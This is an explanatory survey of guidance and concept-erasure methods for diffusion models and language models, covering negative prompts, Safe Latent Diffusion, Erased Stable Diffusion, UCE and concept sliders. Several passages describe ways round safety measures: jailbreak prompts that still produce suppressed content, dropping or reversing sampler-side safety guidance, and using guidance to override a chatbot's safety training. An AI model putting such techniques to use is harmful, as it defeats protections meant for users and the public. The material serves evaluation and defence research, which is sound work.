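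The effect of a negative prompt also depends on when it is applied. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) found that negative prompts begin to take effect only after a critical step, and that applying them too early can distort the image's structure. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) recounts that a negative prompt used only in the early steps can add the unwanted feature to an image that would not otherwise have had it. A negative prompt used in the middle steps can remove the feature, and one used in the late steps has almost no effect.

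Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, identified a flaw in the formula. The distance between the guided prediction ε̂ and ε_neg is α times the distance between ε_pos and ε_neg. As ε_pos and ε_neg approach each other, ε̂ therefore approaches ε_neg, the model's prediction for the content it should avoid. In the toy example, if both prompts give (0.5, 0.0), the sampler uses (0.5, 0.0) for any α.

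A negative prompt can lose some or all of its effect even if it shares no words with the main prompt. Attackers search for jailbreak prompts, often partly gibberish, that produce a suppressed concept without naming it. Jain and colleagues measured the distance between the predictions for the two prompts during sampling and found it below 1.0 in 39 percent of cases for jailbreak prompts, against 10 percent for ordinary ones. The predictions rarely coincide exactly, so the push away from the concept more often weakens than disappears.

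Their remedy starts from the unconditional prediction:

ε̂ = ε_uncond + α(ε_pos − ε_neg)

If the two prompts agree, the sampler now falls back on (0.2, 0.1) in the toy example and generates an image with no particular subject. This takes a third run of the model per step. When the two predictions are already similar, Jain and colleagues also adjust the noisy image to bring them closer together and trigger the fallback. On one set of jailbreak prompts for nudity, 93.7 percent succeeded against unprotected Stable Diffusion, 34.7 percent against a standard negative prompt and 2.1 percent against the full method. For violence, the figures were 99.6, 94.8 and 50.0 percent, though the detector for violence is less reliable. Suppressing one class of object also reduced a classifier's accuracy on images of the other classes from 78.2 to 55.8 percent.

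### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, had already used three predictions to make Stable Diffusion safer. The third comes from a fixed text listing unwanted content, from "hate, harassment, violence" to "brutality, cruelty". Calling this prediction ε_S, the basic rule is

ε̂ = ε_uncond + α[ε_cond − ε_uncond − m · (ε_S − ε_uncond)],

where m is a separate factor for every number in the latent. The factor is zero wherever ε_cond − ε_S reaches a chosen threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a maximum of 1. The aim is to change only the parts of the image that are heading toward the unwanted content. The sampler can also wait for some warm-up steps before applying the push, so that the layout forms first, and it can add momentum, a running average of earlier pushes.

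Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts from real users that seemed likely to produce inappropriate images. Only 1.5 percent of the prompts were toxic as text, so a filter for bad words would have missed nearly all of them. The researchers generated ten images per prompt and checked them with two automatic detectors.

| Method | Share of images flagged |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 39% |
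| Negative prompt | 18% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 29% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 19% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 13% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 9% |

The detectors wrongly flag roughly 9 percent of harmless images, so the maximum setting may have removed nearly all of the real cases. Only the two stronger settings of Schramowski and colleagues' method work better than negative prompting, although they make the claim about the method in general. On Jain and colleagues' jailbreak prompts for nudity, a negative prompt worked better than even the maximum setting, with 34.7 percent of the prompts succeeding against the negative prompt and 42.1 percent against the maximum setting.

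Safe Latent Diffusion also reduced a bias in Stable Diffusion. With the prompt "japanese body", the original model produced nude images over 75 percent of the time, compared with an average of 35 percent across 50 countries. The strong setting lowered the rate for "japanese body" to 12 percent and the average to about 9 percent, although some correlation with country remained.

FID on ordinary captions rose from 14.43 to 18.76 at the maximum setting, but user-study participants judged the safer images at least as good in more than 60 percent of comparisons. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that a single text covering many kinds of harm gives too vague a direction, so weak guidance leaves harmful content in place and strong guidance damages harmless parts of the image. They divide each concept into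 narrower groups and steer only the affected regions toward a safe alternative, such as a clothed person. They also found that common detectors often rate images that have collapsed into noise as safe, which can make an aggressive method look better than it is.

### The same formula for language models

Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues (2024), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the formula to a language model's logits, the scores from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. For each possible token w,

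log p̂(w) = log p(w | text) + α[log p(w | prompt, text) − log p(w | text)],

up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.2 with the prompt, but without it one has 0.1 and the other 0.2. Ordinary sampling treats them equally. At α = 1.5, the first gets a weight of 0.1 × 2^1.5 ≈ 0.28 and the second stays at 0.2, so guidance favours the word that the prompt made more likely. Language models don't need the special training that image models do, because they can already continue a text without its beginning.

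At α = 1.5, the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B reached 81 percent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. The best earlier result without examples in the prompt was 77.9 percent, from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. On arithmetic problems that the models solved step by step, light guidance raised accuracy and produced more answers in a valid format, but accuracy fell at scales above 1.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, a small code model solved 11.0 percent on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8 percent at α = 1.1 and 8.6 percent at α = 2. With 100 attempts per task, even α = 1.1 lowered the share solved from 22.0 to 20.1 percent. Guidance makes the output less varied, as it does with images, and variety helps when there are many attempts.

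Sanchez and colleagues also tried negative prompts on a chatbot. They used the default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as the negative prompt and an edited version, such as one asking for a sad response, as the positive prompt. At α = 3, people judged the guided answer better at following the edited instructions in 75 percent of comparisons. They judged it better at answering the user's question in 52 percent, so guidance did not make the answers less relevant.

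Guidance doubles the computation per token, so Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided ones of twice the size. On five of nine tasks the difference was not statistically significant. The guided models did better on two of the others, and the larger models did better on the remaining two. Useful scales were mostly below 2, lower than for images, possibly because the softmax turns a modest change in the largest logit into a large change in the whole distribution. Sanchez and colleagues also warn that stronger adherence to a prompt could help users override a chatbot's safety training.

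### Leaving guidance out, or training it in

Like other forms of guidance, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion act in the sampler, so anyone who has the weights can leave them out. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still apply them to every request. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the direction of their safety term could make the model generate mainly inappropriate images.

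Developers have also trained ordinary guidance into the weights, mainly for speed. FLUX.1-dev, an image model that Black Forest Labs released in 2024, was trained to reproduce guided predictions in a single pass, with the guidance scale as an extra input. *Drifting Fields are not Conservative* (2026) describes a related approach for another kind of generator, in which the network receives a random scale between 1 and 3 during training. A negative prompt normally replaces the unconditional prediction, but a single pass doesn't compute one. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) and *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) therefore apply the negative push inside the attention layers, and the second works on FLUX-schnell, which needs only four sampling steps. Gandikota and colleagues trained a model to imitate negative guidance, so the push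 away from a concept no longer depends on the sampler.

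## Erased Stable Diffusion: training negative guidance into the weights

An obvious way to keep a concept out of an image model is to remove it from the training data. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the developers removed explicit pictures from LAION, a collection of 5 billion images, and trained the model for 150,000 GPU-hours. Users reported that the filtering may have made the images worse. Gandikota and colleagues found that version 2.0 still produced about half as many images with exposed body parts as version 1.4.

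Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) therefore removes a concept after training. It briefly fine-tunes a finished model until the model imitates negative guidance. The developer only has to supply the name of the concept.

### The training target

Let P(x) be the original model's distribution over images, and P(c | x) the probability that image x shows the concept c. The aim is a new distribution

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η,

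where η sets the strength of the erasure. Dividing by P(c | x) makes an image less likely the more clearly it shows the concept. Taking logarithms and then the gradient gives

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η∇log P(c | x).

By Bayes' rule, ∇log P(c | x) is the difference between the scores with and without the prompt, just as in classifier-free guidance. Converting scores to noise predictions then gives the training target:

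ε_target = ε_uncond − η(ε_cond − ε_uncond)

This is the guidance formula with a scale of −η. In the toy example, η = 1 gives the target (−0.1, 0.2). After successful training, the model outputs this target for the prompt instead of its original (0.5, 0.0).

Ordinary guidance then strengthens the effect, so raising the guidance scale moves the prediction further from the concept instead of toward it. At a guidance scale of 3, the original model's guided prediction was (1.1, −0.2). If training has left the unconditional prediction at (0.2, 0.1), the erased model's guided prediction is (0.2, 0.1) + 3 × (−0.3, 0.1) = (−0.7, 0.4).

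Like negative guidance at a fixed scale, the target also pushes on images that almost certainly lack the concept. Dividing by P(c | x) gives an image with a 0.01 percent chance of showing the concept 100 times the weight of one with a 1 percent chance. Some of the push is therefore unnecessary and may distort harmless images.

There is also a gap between the derivation and the training. P_new is a distribution over all images, whatever the prompt, but training only corrects the prediction for the prompt c. What happens with other prompts depends on how the change in the weights carries over to them. (Gandikota later adapted this target to language models, in a method called Erasure of Language Memory.)

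### A frozen teacher and a tuned copy

Training uses two copies of the diffusion network. One stays frozen and acts as the teacher, while the other starts from the same weights and learns. In each round, the program runs the tuned copy on the prompt c, starting from noise, and stops partway to get a partly denoised latent xₜ. It then runs the frozen copy on xₜ twice, with and without the prompt, and combines the two predictions into the target. Finally, it adjusts the tuned copy to reduce

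L = ‖ε_tuned(xₜ, c, t) − [ε_uncond − η(ε_cond − ε_uncond)]‖².

Gandikota and colleagues repeat this for 1,000 gradient steps, with one latent per step. Ordinary diffusion training needs real images because the target is the noise added to them. Here the frozen copy supplies the target and the tuned copy supplies the latents, so this method needs no images.

The teacher has to stay frozen, because otherwise the target would change during training. Suppose the tuned copy has learned to output (−0.1, 0.2) for the prompt. If the program computed the target from that copy, it would get (0.2, 0.1) − (−0.3, 0.1) = (0.5, 0.0), which is the original prediction for the concept, so training would start to undo the erasure.

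To remove one particular picture, a developer can add noise to that picture instead of generating latents. Erasing Van Gogh's "The Starry Night" this way had little effect on his general style, but erasing many artworks together began to alter other famous works the model had memorised.

### Which layers to change

Because the prompt acts through the cross-attention layers, changing only those layers should mainly affect prompts that name the concept. Gandikota and colleagues call this version ESD-x and recommend it for artists' styles. The other version, ESD-u, changes only the remaining layers, which help to draw a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. They recommend ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

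When used to erase Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it when the prompt named him and barely changed images in other artists' styles. ESD-u also removed elements of his style from those other images.

However, ESD-x's erasure can partly carry over to other wordings of the same concept. In one test, Gandikota and colleagues erased paraphrases such as "A famous landmark of Paris" and then asked for the Eiffel Tower by name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images before the edit and in 38 on average afterward.

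### Artists, objects and nudity

In the test on artists, 13 participants looked at five real works by an artist, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made a sixth image. The study covered four modern artists and one illustrated series that Stable Diffusion users were known to imitate. Genuine works scored 3.85 on average, and imitations by the unedited model scored 3.21, slightly more than genuine works by a similar artist (3.16). ESD-x lowered the score for imitations to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for a negative prompt. When the methods targeted a different artist, imitations still scored 2.92 with ESD-x, 2.50 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.44 with a negative prompt. ESD-x therefore removed the targeted style most effectively and affected other artists' styles least, at least for prompts that named the artist.

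Whole classes of object were harder. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten ImageNet classes one at a time, generated 500 images per class, and checked how often a standard classifier recognised the object. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Erased class | That class, before | That class, after | Other nine classes, before | Other nine classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 78.7 | 71.6 |
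| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 76.0 | 65.4 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 77.4 | 51.5 |
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 75.8 | 49.4 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 |

Erasing the French horn removed it almost completely, but the model also lost about a third of its accuracy on the other classes. Erasing churches sometimes removed only a distinctive detail, such as the cross, and the model still drew the building.

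To test how well ESD removes nudity, the researchers generated images from the 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had collected, then ran a nudity detector on the images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts. A short fine-tuning run with ESD-u cut that to 134, a reduction of 83 percent. Version 2.0, for which the whole model was retrained on filtered data, still produced 417.

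ESD-u did less well on a wider test, which combined the nudity detector with a stricter classifier for offensive content in general. On the prompts labelled sexual, this combination flagged 35 percent of the original model's images and 16 percent of ESD-u's. For Safe Latent Diffusion, it flagged 14 percent at the medium setting and 6 percent at the maximum. Even with η = 10, 8 percent of ESD-u's images were still flagged.

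Raising η also does more damage. In a test on the ten object classes, erasing nudity with η = 1 reduced the classifier's accuracy by 7 percent. With η = 3, the model produced 88 percent fewer nude images than the original, and accuracy fell by 14 percent. With η = 10, it produced 92 percent fewer, and accuracy fell by 34 percent. Most of the erasure therefore comes from η = 1, the weakest setting, and each further gain brings a larger drop in accuracy than the last.

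### The claim that nobody can undo the erasure

The main argument for changing the weights was that the erasure would be permanent, whereas users can leave out filters and guidance. Gandikota and colleagues write in their abstract that their erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Elsewhere in the paper, they more cautiously call the method "difficult to circumvent".

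Their experiments better support the cautious version. They show that ordinary prompts rarely produce the concept any more, and that there is no separate filter to switch off. They did not test whether searching for unusual prompts or retraining the edited model could bring the concept back, though other researchers soon did. The protection also depends on users having only the edited weights. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already public, so the claim matters mainly for models that a developer edits before their first release.

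### Replacing a concept with a broader one

ESD trains the model to move away from a concept but doesn't specify what it should draw instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), published at about the same time, has the developer choose a replacement, called an anchor, which is usually a broader concept that includes the target. A request for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, should then produce some ordinary cat, and a request for a Van Gogh should produce some painting.

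Formally, they minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the images that the original model makes for the anchor c and those that the edited model makes for the target c*. For a diffusion model, this reduces to matching noise predictions:

L = wₜ‖ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε_tuned(xₜ, c*, t)‖

Here wₜ is a weight that depends on the noise level. If the model predicts (0.5, 0.0) for "Grumpy Cat" and (0.4, 0.1) for "cat", training moves the "Grumpy Cat" prediction to the "cat" prediction. ESD would move it past the unconditional prediction.

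The latents come from adding fresh noise to 1,000 images that the original model generates for the anchor. To save memory, Kumari and colleagues take the anchor prediction from the network being tuned, with the gradient blocked, instead of keeping a frozen copy. This assumes that the network's predictions for "cat" will barely change. Training on "Grumpy Cat" can change them because the two prompts share a word, so a second loss term trains the model on ordinary anchor images to help keep them stable. Training takes about five minutes per concept.

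"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" also tests two simpler approaches. One was to train the model to do badly on pictures of the target, but this damaged closely related concepts. The other was to pair the target's prompt with anchor images and train as usual. This worked, but it was slower and preserved related concepts less well.

The choice of layers mattered here too. Changing only the text embedding erased the concept, but a small spelling mistake in the prompt brought it back. Changing the cross-attention layers was more robust to misspelling but harmed related concepts slightly more. Kumari and colleagues define their aim as preventing the model from generating a concept when prompted for it, which is more modest than removing what the model has learned about it.

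### Solving for the new weights directly

A cross-attention layer multiplies each text embedding c by one matrix to get a key and by another to get a value. Because these operations are linear, a developer can calculate new matrices without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) do this in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* with a method called UCE, which builds on earlier formulas for editing image models and for editing facts in language models.

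Let W₀ be one of the original matrices, E the set of concepts to edit and P the set to preserve. Each edited concept cᵢ gets a new output vᵢ*, which is W₀ times the embedding of a replacement text. For an artist the replacement might be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. The new matrix W should minimise

Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖².

The first sum redirects the erased concepts, and the second keeps the outputs for the preserved ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

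W = (Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ) · (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

With only a few concepts, the second bracket has no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which describes a sparse variant of UCE, explains that an extra term in the objective guarantees one. An earlier method used the penalty λ‖W − W₀‖² for this purpose. With that penalty, a single concept to erase and nothing to preserve, the solution simplifies to

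W = W₀ + (v* − W₀c)cᵀ / (‖c‖² + λ).

This weight change has rank 1, like the smallest possible low-rank adapter. For any other text embedding x, it shifts the output in the direction v* − W₀c by an amount proportional to c · x. The output stays the same if x is at right angles to c, and moves partway toward the replacement if x is similar to c. Erasing one artist can therefore alter similar ones, which is why a list of concepts to preserve helps.

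The calculation takes less than a minute. On the ten object classes, UCE reduced average accuracy on the erased class to 2.6 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for ESD-u, and left accuracy on the other classes at 79.8 percent, slightly above the original 78.2. ESD-u did better on nudity, reducing the number of flagged images by 64 percent, compared with 49 percent for UCE. The original paper had reported 83 percent for ESD-u. The prompts probably explain much of the difference between objects and nudity. An edit to cross-attention acts on the words that name the concept, and every object prompt named the class, while many of the nudity prompts never mention nudity.

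UCE can erase many concepts at once. Erasing 100 artists while preserving 900 others left FID on ordinary captions at 15.09, close to the original 14.49. With 500 artists erased, FID rose to 72.40 and the images no longer matched their prompts well. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to generate good images.

### The choice of replacement

"Art", "cat" and the empty prompt are convenient replacements, but not necessarily the best. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) took 25 ImageNet classes in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles, and erased one class from each group using seven different replacements. They then measured how well the model could still generate all 25 classes.

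Replacing a concept with a synonym did the least damage to other concepts, but it also erased the least, because the model kept drawing nearly the same thing. Unrelated concepts caused about as much damage as the empty prompt. Closely related concepts that were not synonyms worked best, such as replacing the English springer with another dog breed, the Clumber spaniel. These preserved the other classes better than the general category "dog" did, so a broader concept of the kind Kumari and colleagues use is a reasonable choice but not the best one.

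Whatever the replacement, erasing a concept mostly damaged related concepts. Erasing the English springer made the model worse at drawing other dogs, but not most vehicles or buildings. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), which the model had drawn poorly from the start and which got worse after almost any edit. A test on unrelated objects can therefore make an erasure method look more precise than it is.

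Bui and colleagues automated the search for a replacement. During training, their program repeatedly looks for the replacement that differs most from the erased concept and is most damaged by the current edit. It then trains the model to map the erased concept to that replacement while preserving the replacement itself. A close relative isn't always acceptable, because the nearest relative of one living artist's style is another artist's style, which the edited model would then imitate.

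### Erasure in flow-matching models

By 2026, the leading open image models were flow-matching transformers such as FLUX, which predict a velocity v instead of the noise. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls ESD incompatible with them for this reason, but the mathematics carries over directly. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, use the target

v_target = v_uncond − η(v_cond − v_uncond).

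Substituting ε = xₜ + (1 − t) · v into ESD's target gives exactly this formula, and the squared error changes only by a factor of (1 − t)².

The architecture causes more trouble because FLUX has no separate cross-attention for ESD-x to tune or for UCE to edit. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) still describes both ESD-x and ESD-u among its baselines, although the distinction comes from the U-Net. For ESD, researchers now usually train low-rank adapters on the query and key matrices of the joint attention layers. They have moved UCE's edit to the layers that receive the text embeddings before any attention takes place.

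FLUX also uses a different text encoder, T5, a language model whose embeddings for single words reflect meaning poorly. When Fan and colleagues searched its vocabulary for the words closest to "nude", the top three were "lean", "deer" and "girl". They therefore ask a separate language model to suggest which concepts to preserve. They also found that blocking attention to the unwanted word fails if the user misspells it, for example by writing "Nikke" for "Nike".

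Results for erasing nudity from FLUX vary widely. Three tests draw on Schramowski and colleagues' prompts but measure different things: *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of images that a detector flags, *FlowErase-RL* (2026) counts exposed body parts, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) counts detections of inappropriate content. EraseAnything is the predecessor of Fan and colleagues' method.

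| Test | Unedited FLUX | ESD | UCE | EraseAnything | The testers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grebe and colleagues | 20.20% | 17.62% | 18.69% | 17.73% | 6.77% |
| *FlowErase-RL* | 602 | 419 | not tested | 360 | 53 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 605 | not tested | 173 | 199 | 153 |

ESD reduced nudity by 13 percent in one test and 30 percent in the other, far less than the 83 percent that its developers reported for Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE's reductions of 7 and 71 percent are even harder to reconcile. *EraseFlow* (2025) reports a result closer to the lower figure, a fall from 36.66 to 33.09. The studies used different measures, prompt selections and settings. Kumar and colleagues may have applied a stronger edit, since UCE raised FID from 21.32 to 30.71 in their test. In all these comparisons the researchers were testing their own method against older ones, so the rankings deserve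 some caution.

ESD works much better on FLUX when the concept is narrow. Grebe and colleagues used it to erase Albert Einstein, and a classifier then recognised him in only 1 of 100 images. But the model also became much worse at drawing other famous people, and recognition of three politicians fell from 100 to 55 percent. UCE erased Einstein completely and kept recognition of the politicians at 77 percent. ESD was hardly selective in *FlowErase-RL*'s test on objects, where the model kept about 55 percent of its original accuracy on both the erased classes and the others.

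Newer methods combine or replace the ideas from 2023. Grebe and colleagues' method, GEM, trains the model's velocity for the unwanted prompt toward the velocity for a safe replacement, such as "fully dressed" for nudity, and away from its original value. This combines Kumari and colleagues' anchor with ESD's push away from the concept. *FlowErase-RL* uses reinforcement learning. The model generates groups of images, and the reward comes from a nudity detector and a measure of how well each image fits a harmless version of the prompt. A second reward protects unrelated prompts. Fan and colleagues extend erasure to video, where a concept missing from the first frame can return in later ones through the layers that link frames.

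Kumar and colleagues replace the layer that takes text into the model with a newly trained one that splits its input into many separate features. To erase a concept, they redirect the features that respond to it so that these features produce the output for an empty text. Successive edits do not build on one another, whereas UCE deteriorated sharply as they removed up to ten styles in turn. They describe the new layer as impossible to remove even for someone with full access to the weights, a claim much like the one for ESD, but FLUX's original weights are public, so a user could put the old layer back.

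## Concept Sliders: one attribute, one low-rank weight change

Erased Stable Diffusion changes a model in one direction and by a fixed amount, so the developer has to retrain it with a different η to make the effect stronger or weaker. In November 2023, Gandikota and colleagues adapted the method so that the user can choose the strength and direction during generation. Their concept sliders are low-rank adapters, each trained for one attribute, such as a person's age. A positive setting makes the people in an image older, and a negative one makes them younger.

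An open-source project, *LECO* (p1atdev, 2023), had already come close to this. LECO, short for "low-rank adaptation for erasing concepts", trains a low-rank adapter with a version of Erased Stable Diffusion's method, and users can scale the adapter or reverse its sign. Its developer reports that one adapter gave drawn characters cat ears at strengths of 1 to 3 and prevented them at −1 to −3. Gandikota and colleagues cite LECO and credit it to Tingrui Zhou, a co-author of *Concept Sliders*. LECO's settings already let users choose the two prompts whose difference defines the edit, and the Gandikota group's released code has nearly the same settings. *Concept Sliders* added a derivation, a way to hold other attributes fixed, training on pairs of images, and measurements of how well the method works.

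### The training target

Let c_t be the concept that the slider applies to, such as "person". Let c₊ be the attribute to strengthen ("old person") and c₋ its opposite ("young person"). The aim is a new distribution

P_new(X | c_t) ∝ P(X | c_t) · (P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X))^η.

An image X gains weight if it looks more old than young. An image with probabilities of 0.6 for "old" and 0.1 for "young" has a ratio of 6, and one with 0.2 and 0.4 has a ratio of 0.5. The first image's weight relative to the second's therefore grows by a factor of 12 at η = 1 and 144 at η = 2.

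Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

∇log P(X | c_t) + η[∇log P(c₊ | X) − ∇log P(c₋ | X)].

By Bayes' rule, each term in the brackets is a score with a prompt minus the score without one. The score without a prompt appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves a difference between two prompted scores. In terms of noise, the training target is

ε_target = ε_base + η(ε₊ − ε₋),

where ε_base is the original model's prediction for c_t. Suppose ε_base is (0.4, 0.3), ε₊ is (0.5, 0.1) and ε₋ is (0.1, 0.2). The difference is (0.4, −0.1), so at η = 1 the target is (0.8, 0.2). Exchanging the two attribute prompts would give (0.0, 0.4) instead.

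Training works as in Erased Stable Diffusion, except that the frozen original model makes three predictions and only the adapter changes. Gandikota and colleagues trained each slider for 500 rounds, mostly on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models. Training corrects predictions only for "person", but they found that the change carries over to prompts such as "doctor" and "barista".

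### Keeping other attributes fixed

The difference between "old person" and "young person" contains more than age. If the model associates old people with men, the difference also points toward men. Gandikota and colleagues warn in their code notes that a plain age slider makes all old people male.

Their remedy is to define the direction with several pairs of prompts. Each pair names the same race or gender on both sides, for example "Asian old person" and "Asian young person". With a set 𝒫 of such preservation terms, the target becomes

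ε_target = ε_base + η Σ_𝒫 [ε(c₊, p) − ε(c₋, p)].

Since both prompts in a pair specify the same race, most of what the model associates with race should cancel in the subtraction. But the formula doesn't directly penalise a change of race, whereas Unified Concept Editing holds the outputs for its list of preserved concepts fixed. The formula also adds the differences instead of averaging them, so a longer list of these terms has a stronger effect unless the developer lowers η.

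### Strength and timing

Gandikota and colleagues report that raising α, the adapter strength the user sets during generation, strengthens the edit in the same way as retraining with a larger η. This is an empirical finding. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the two methods aren't guaranteed to match, and doubling α doesn't necessarily double the shift in the prediction or the apparent change in age.

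The text-based target also trains the adapter in only one direction, so reversing the adapter's sign is an extrapolation. It works better for some attributes than others. In tests of 15 sliders at 12 strengths, sliders for pairs such as "expensive" and "cheap" responded about equally in both directions. A slider for glasses had a limited range on the negative side, presumably because a face without glasses has none to remove.

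The sampler first runs the original model with α = 0, so that the layout can form, and then switches the slider on. Switching it on earlier strengthens the edit but changes more of the picture. On average, the best compromise was to switch between noise levels 850 and 750 out of 1,000, after the first 15 to 25 percent of the noise schedule. Safe Latent Diffusion's warm-up steps serve the same purpose.

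Sliders can also edit real photographs. The user adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt until the model reproduces the photograph, then generates it again with the slider on.

### Sliders from image pairs and from StyleGAN

Some attributes, such as the exact shape of an eyebrow, are hard to put into words. For these, Gandikota and colleagues train the adapter on pairs of images that differ in the attribute. Their instructions suggest four to six pairs in one place and six to eight in another. If A is the image with small eyes and B the matching image with large eyes, the loss is

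L = ‖ε₋α(x_t^A, t) − ε‖² + ‖ε₊α(x_t^B, t) − ε‖²,

where ε is the noise added to the image, and ε₋α and ε₊α are the model's predictions with the adapter at negative and positive strength. This is ordinary diffusion training, except that the adapter has to explain A when reversed and B when applied normally. At the start of training, anything that the two images share pulls the adapter in opposite directions and largely cancels. What remains is the difference between them. Unlike the text-based target, this loss trains both signs.

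On a set of faces with small and large eyes, the slider increased the average eye area to 2.75 times its original size, with an image distance of 0.06 from the original. Textual Inversion and Custom Diffusion, two common methods for teaching a model a new concept from example pictures, changed eye size less but changed the images more overall, with distances of 0.21 and 0.23. They also picked up irrelevant features that many of the examples shared, such as blue eyes or blonde hair.

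The same loss can transfer a control from StyleGAN to a diffusion model. The researchers chose three StyleGAN units, which control the cheekbones, the width of the left side of the face and the distance between the eyes. They scaled each unit up and down, collected the resulting images and trained a slider on them. The diffusion model learns the control only from these images. The researchers support this transfer with example images but no measurements.

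### Results for age

Gandikota and colleagues used three measures, each on 2,500 images. CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and the CLIP change is how much the edit raises that score for a text describing the desired edit. LPIPS compares the features that an image-recognition network computes for the original and edited images, and a low value means the two are similar. Interference is the share of images in which the person's race or gender changed. The paper calls it a percentage but prints values such as 0.10, which presumably means 10 percent.

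Concept Sliders compares the slider with two other methods. Prompt-to-Prompt, from 2022, changes the prompt but reuses cross-attention from the original generation to preserve the layout. The other adds guidance toward "old person" after the first sampling steps.

| Method | CLIP change | LPIPS | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept slider | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Slider without preservation terms | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
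| Slider without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Added guidance | 3.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

For age, the slider produced the largest change in the intended attribute and the smallest change to the image overall. Its advantage was less consistent for other concepts. Prompt-to-Prompt was about as effective at making vehicles look rusty, with a CLIP change of 7.67 compared with 7.60 for the slider, but it altered the images much more.

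Without the preservation terms, the slider interfered with race and gender about as often as the other methods. Most of its advantage on this measure therefore comes from the extra prompts, which the other methods did not use. The low-rank limit has a separate benefit. Gandikota and colleagues think it forces training to find the smallest change that produces the attribute, whereas an unrestricted change also alters backgrounds and clothing.

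Concept Sliders reports that some interference remains and that someone has to choose the preservation terms by hand, though an automatic method would be preferable. It also notes that the delayed start preserves the layout but weakens the edit.

### Hands, repairs and fifty sliders at once

SDXL often drew hands with extra, missing or misplaced fingers. Gandikota and colleagues trained a slider toward phrases such as "realistic hands, five fingers" and away from "poorly drawn hands". They generated 150 images without the slider and 150 with it, using the same prompts and starting noise, and asked online raters to look for faults. By majority vote, raters judged the hands distorted in 62 percent of the images made without the slider and 22 percent of those made with it. The model could evidently draw better hands than it usually did. But they didn't compare the slider with using the same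 phrases as an ordinary prompt and negative prompt, so it's unclear how much the slider itself contributed.

A more general "repair" slider reduced warped faces and floating objects. Raters judged its images more realistic about 80 percent of the time. FID, by contrast, improved when the slider distorted the images, which is another reason not to rely on FID alone.

To combine sliders, the program adds their weight changes:

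W = W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂ + …

Gandikota and colleagues combined up to 50 sliders in one image, with descriptions that together far exceed SDXL's limit of 77 tokens per prompt. They write that this doesn't degrade the output, but for 50 sliders they support the claim only with example pictures. Fifty adapters of rank 4 can add up to a change of rank 200, so the rank of the combined change is no longer very tightly limited.

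Later work gives reasons to doubt that many sliders can be combined reliably. *CompSlider*, a 2025 paper on controlling several attributes together, reports that combined sliders interfere with one another. In *Measured Sliders*, Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) jointly trained five adapters on measured properties such as brightness and contrast, and penalised each adapter for changing the other properties. With two adapters active, both properties moved in the requested direction in 96.7 percent of images. With three active, all three did so in 86.1 percent. When Chen and colleagues also required changes of roughly the right size and little effect on anything else, the pass rate fell to 45.2 percent with two adapters and 15.1 percent with three. There is little reason to expect 50 separately trained sliders to do better.

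The follow-up paper *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) breaks down what a model can draw into sliders that users can combine, without naming the attributes in advance.

### Sliders without training

The slider formula uses only three predictions from the original model, which a sampler can compute directly. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) does this at every step after an initial period with the base prompt alone. It needs no adapter, so the same code works for images, video and audio. Unlike the added guidance that Gandikota and colleagues tested, it also subtracts the prediction for the opposite attribute.

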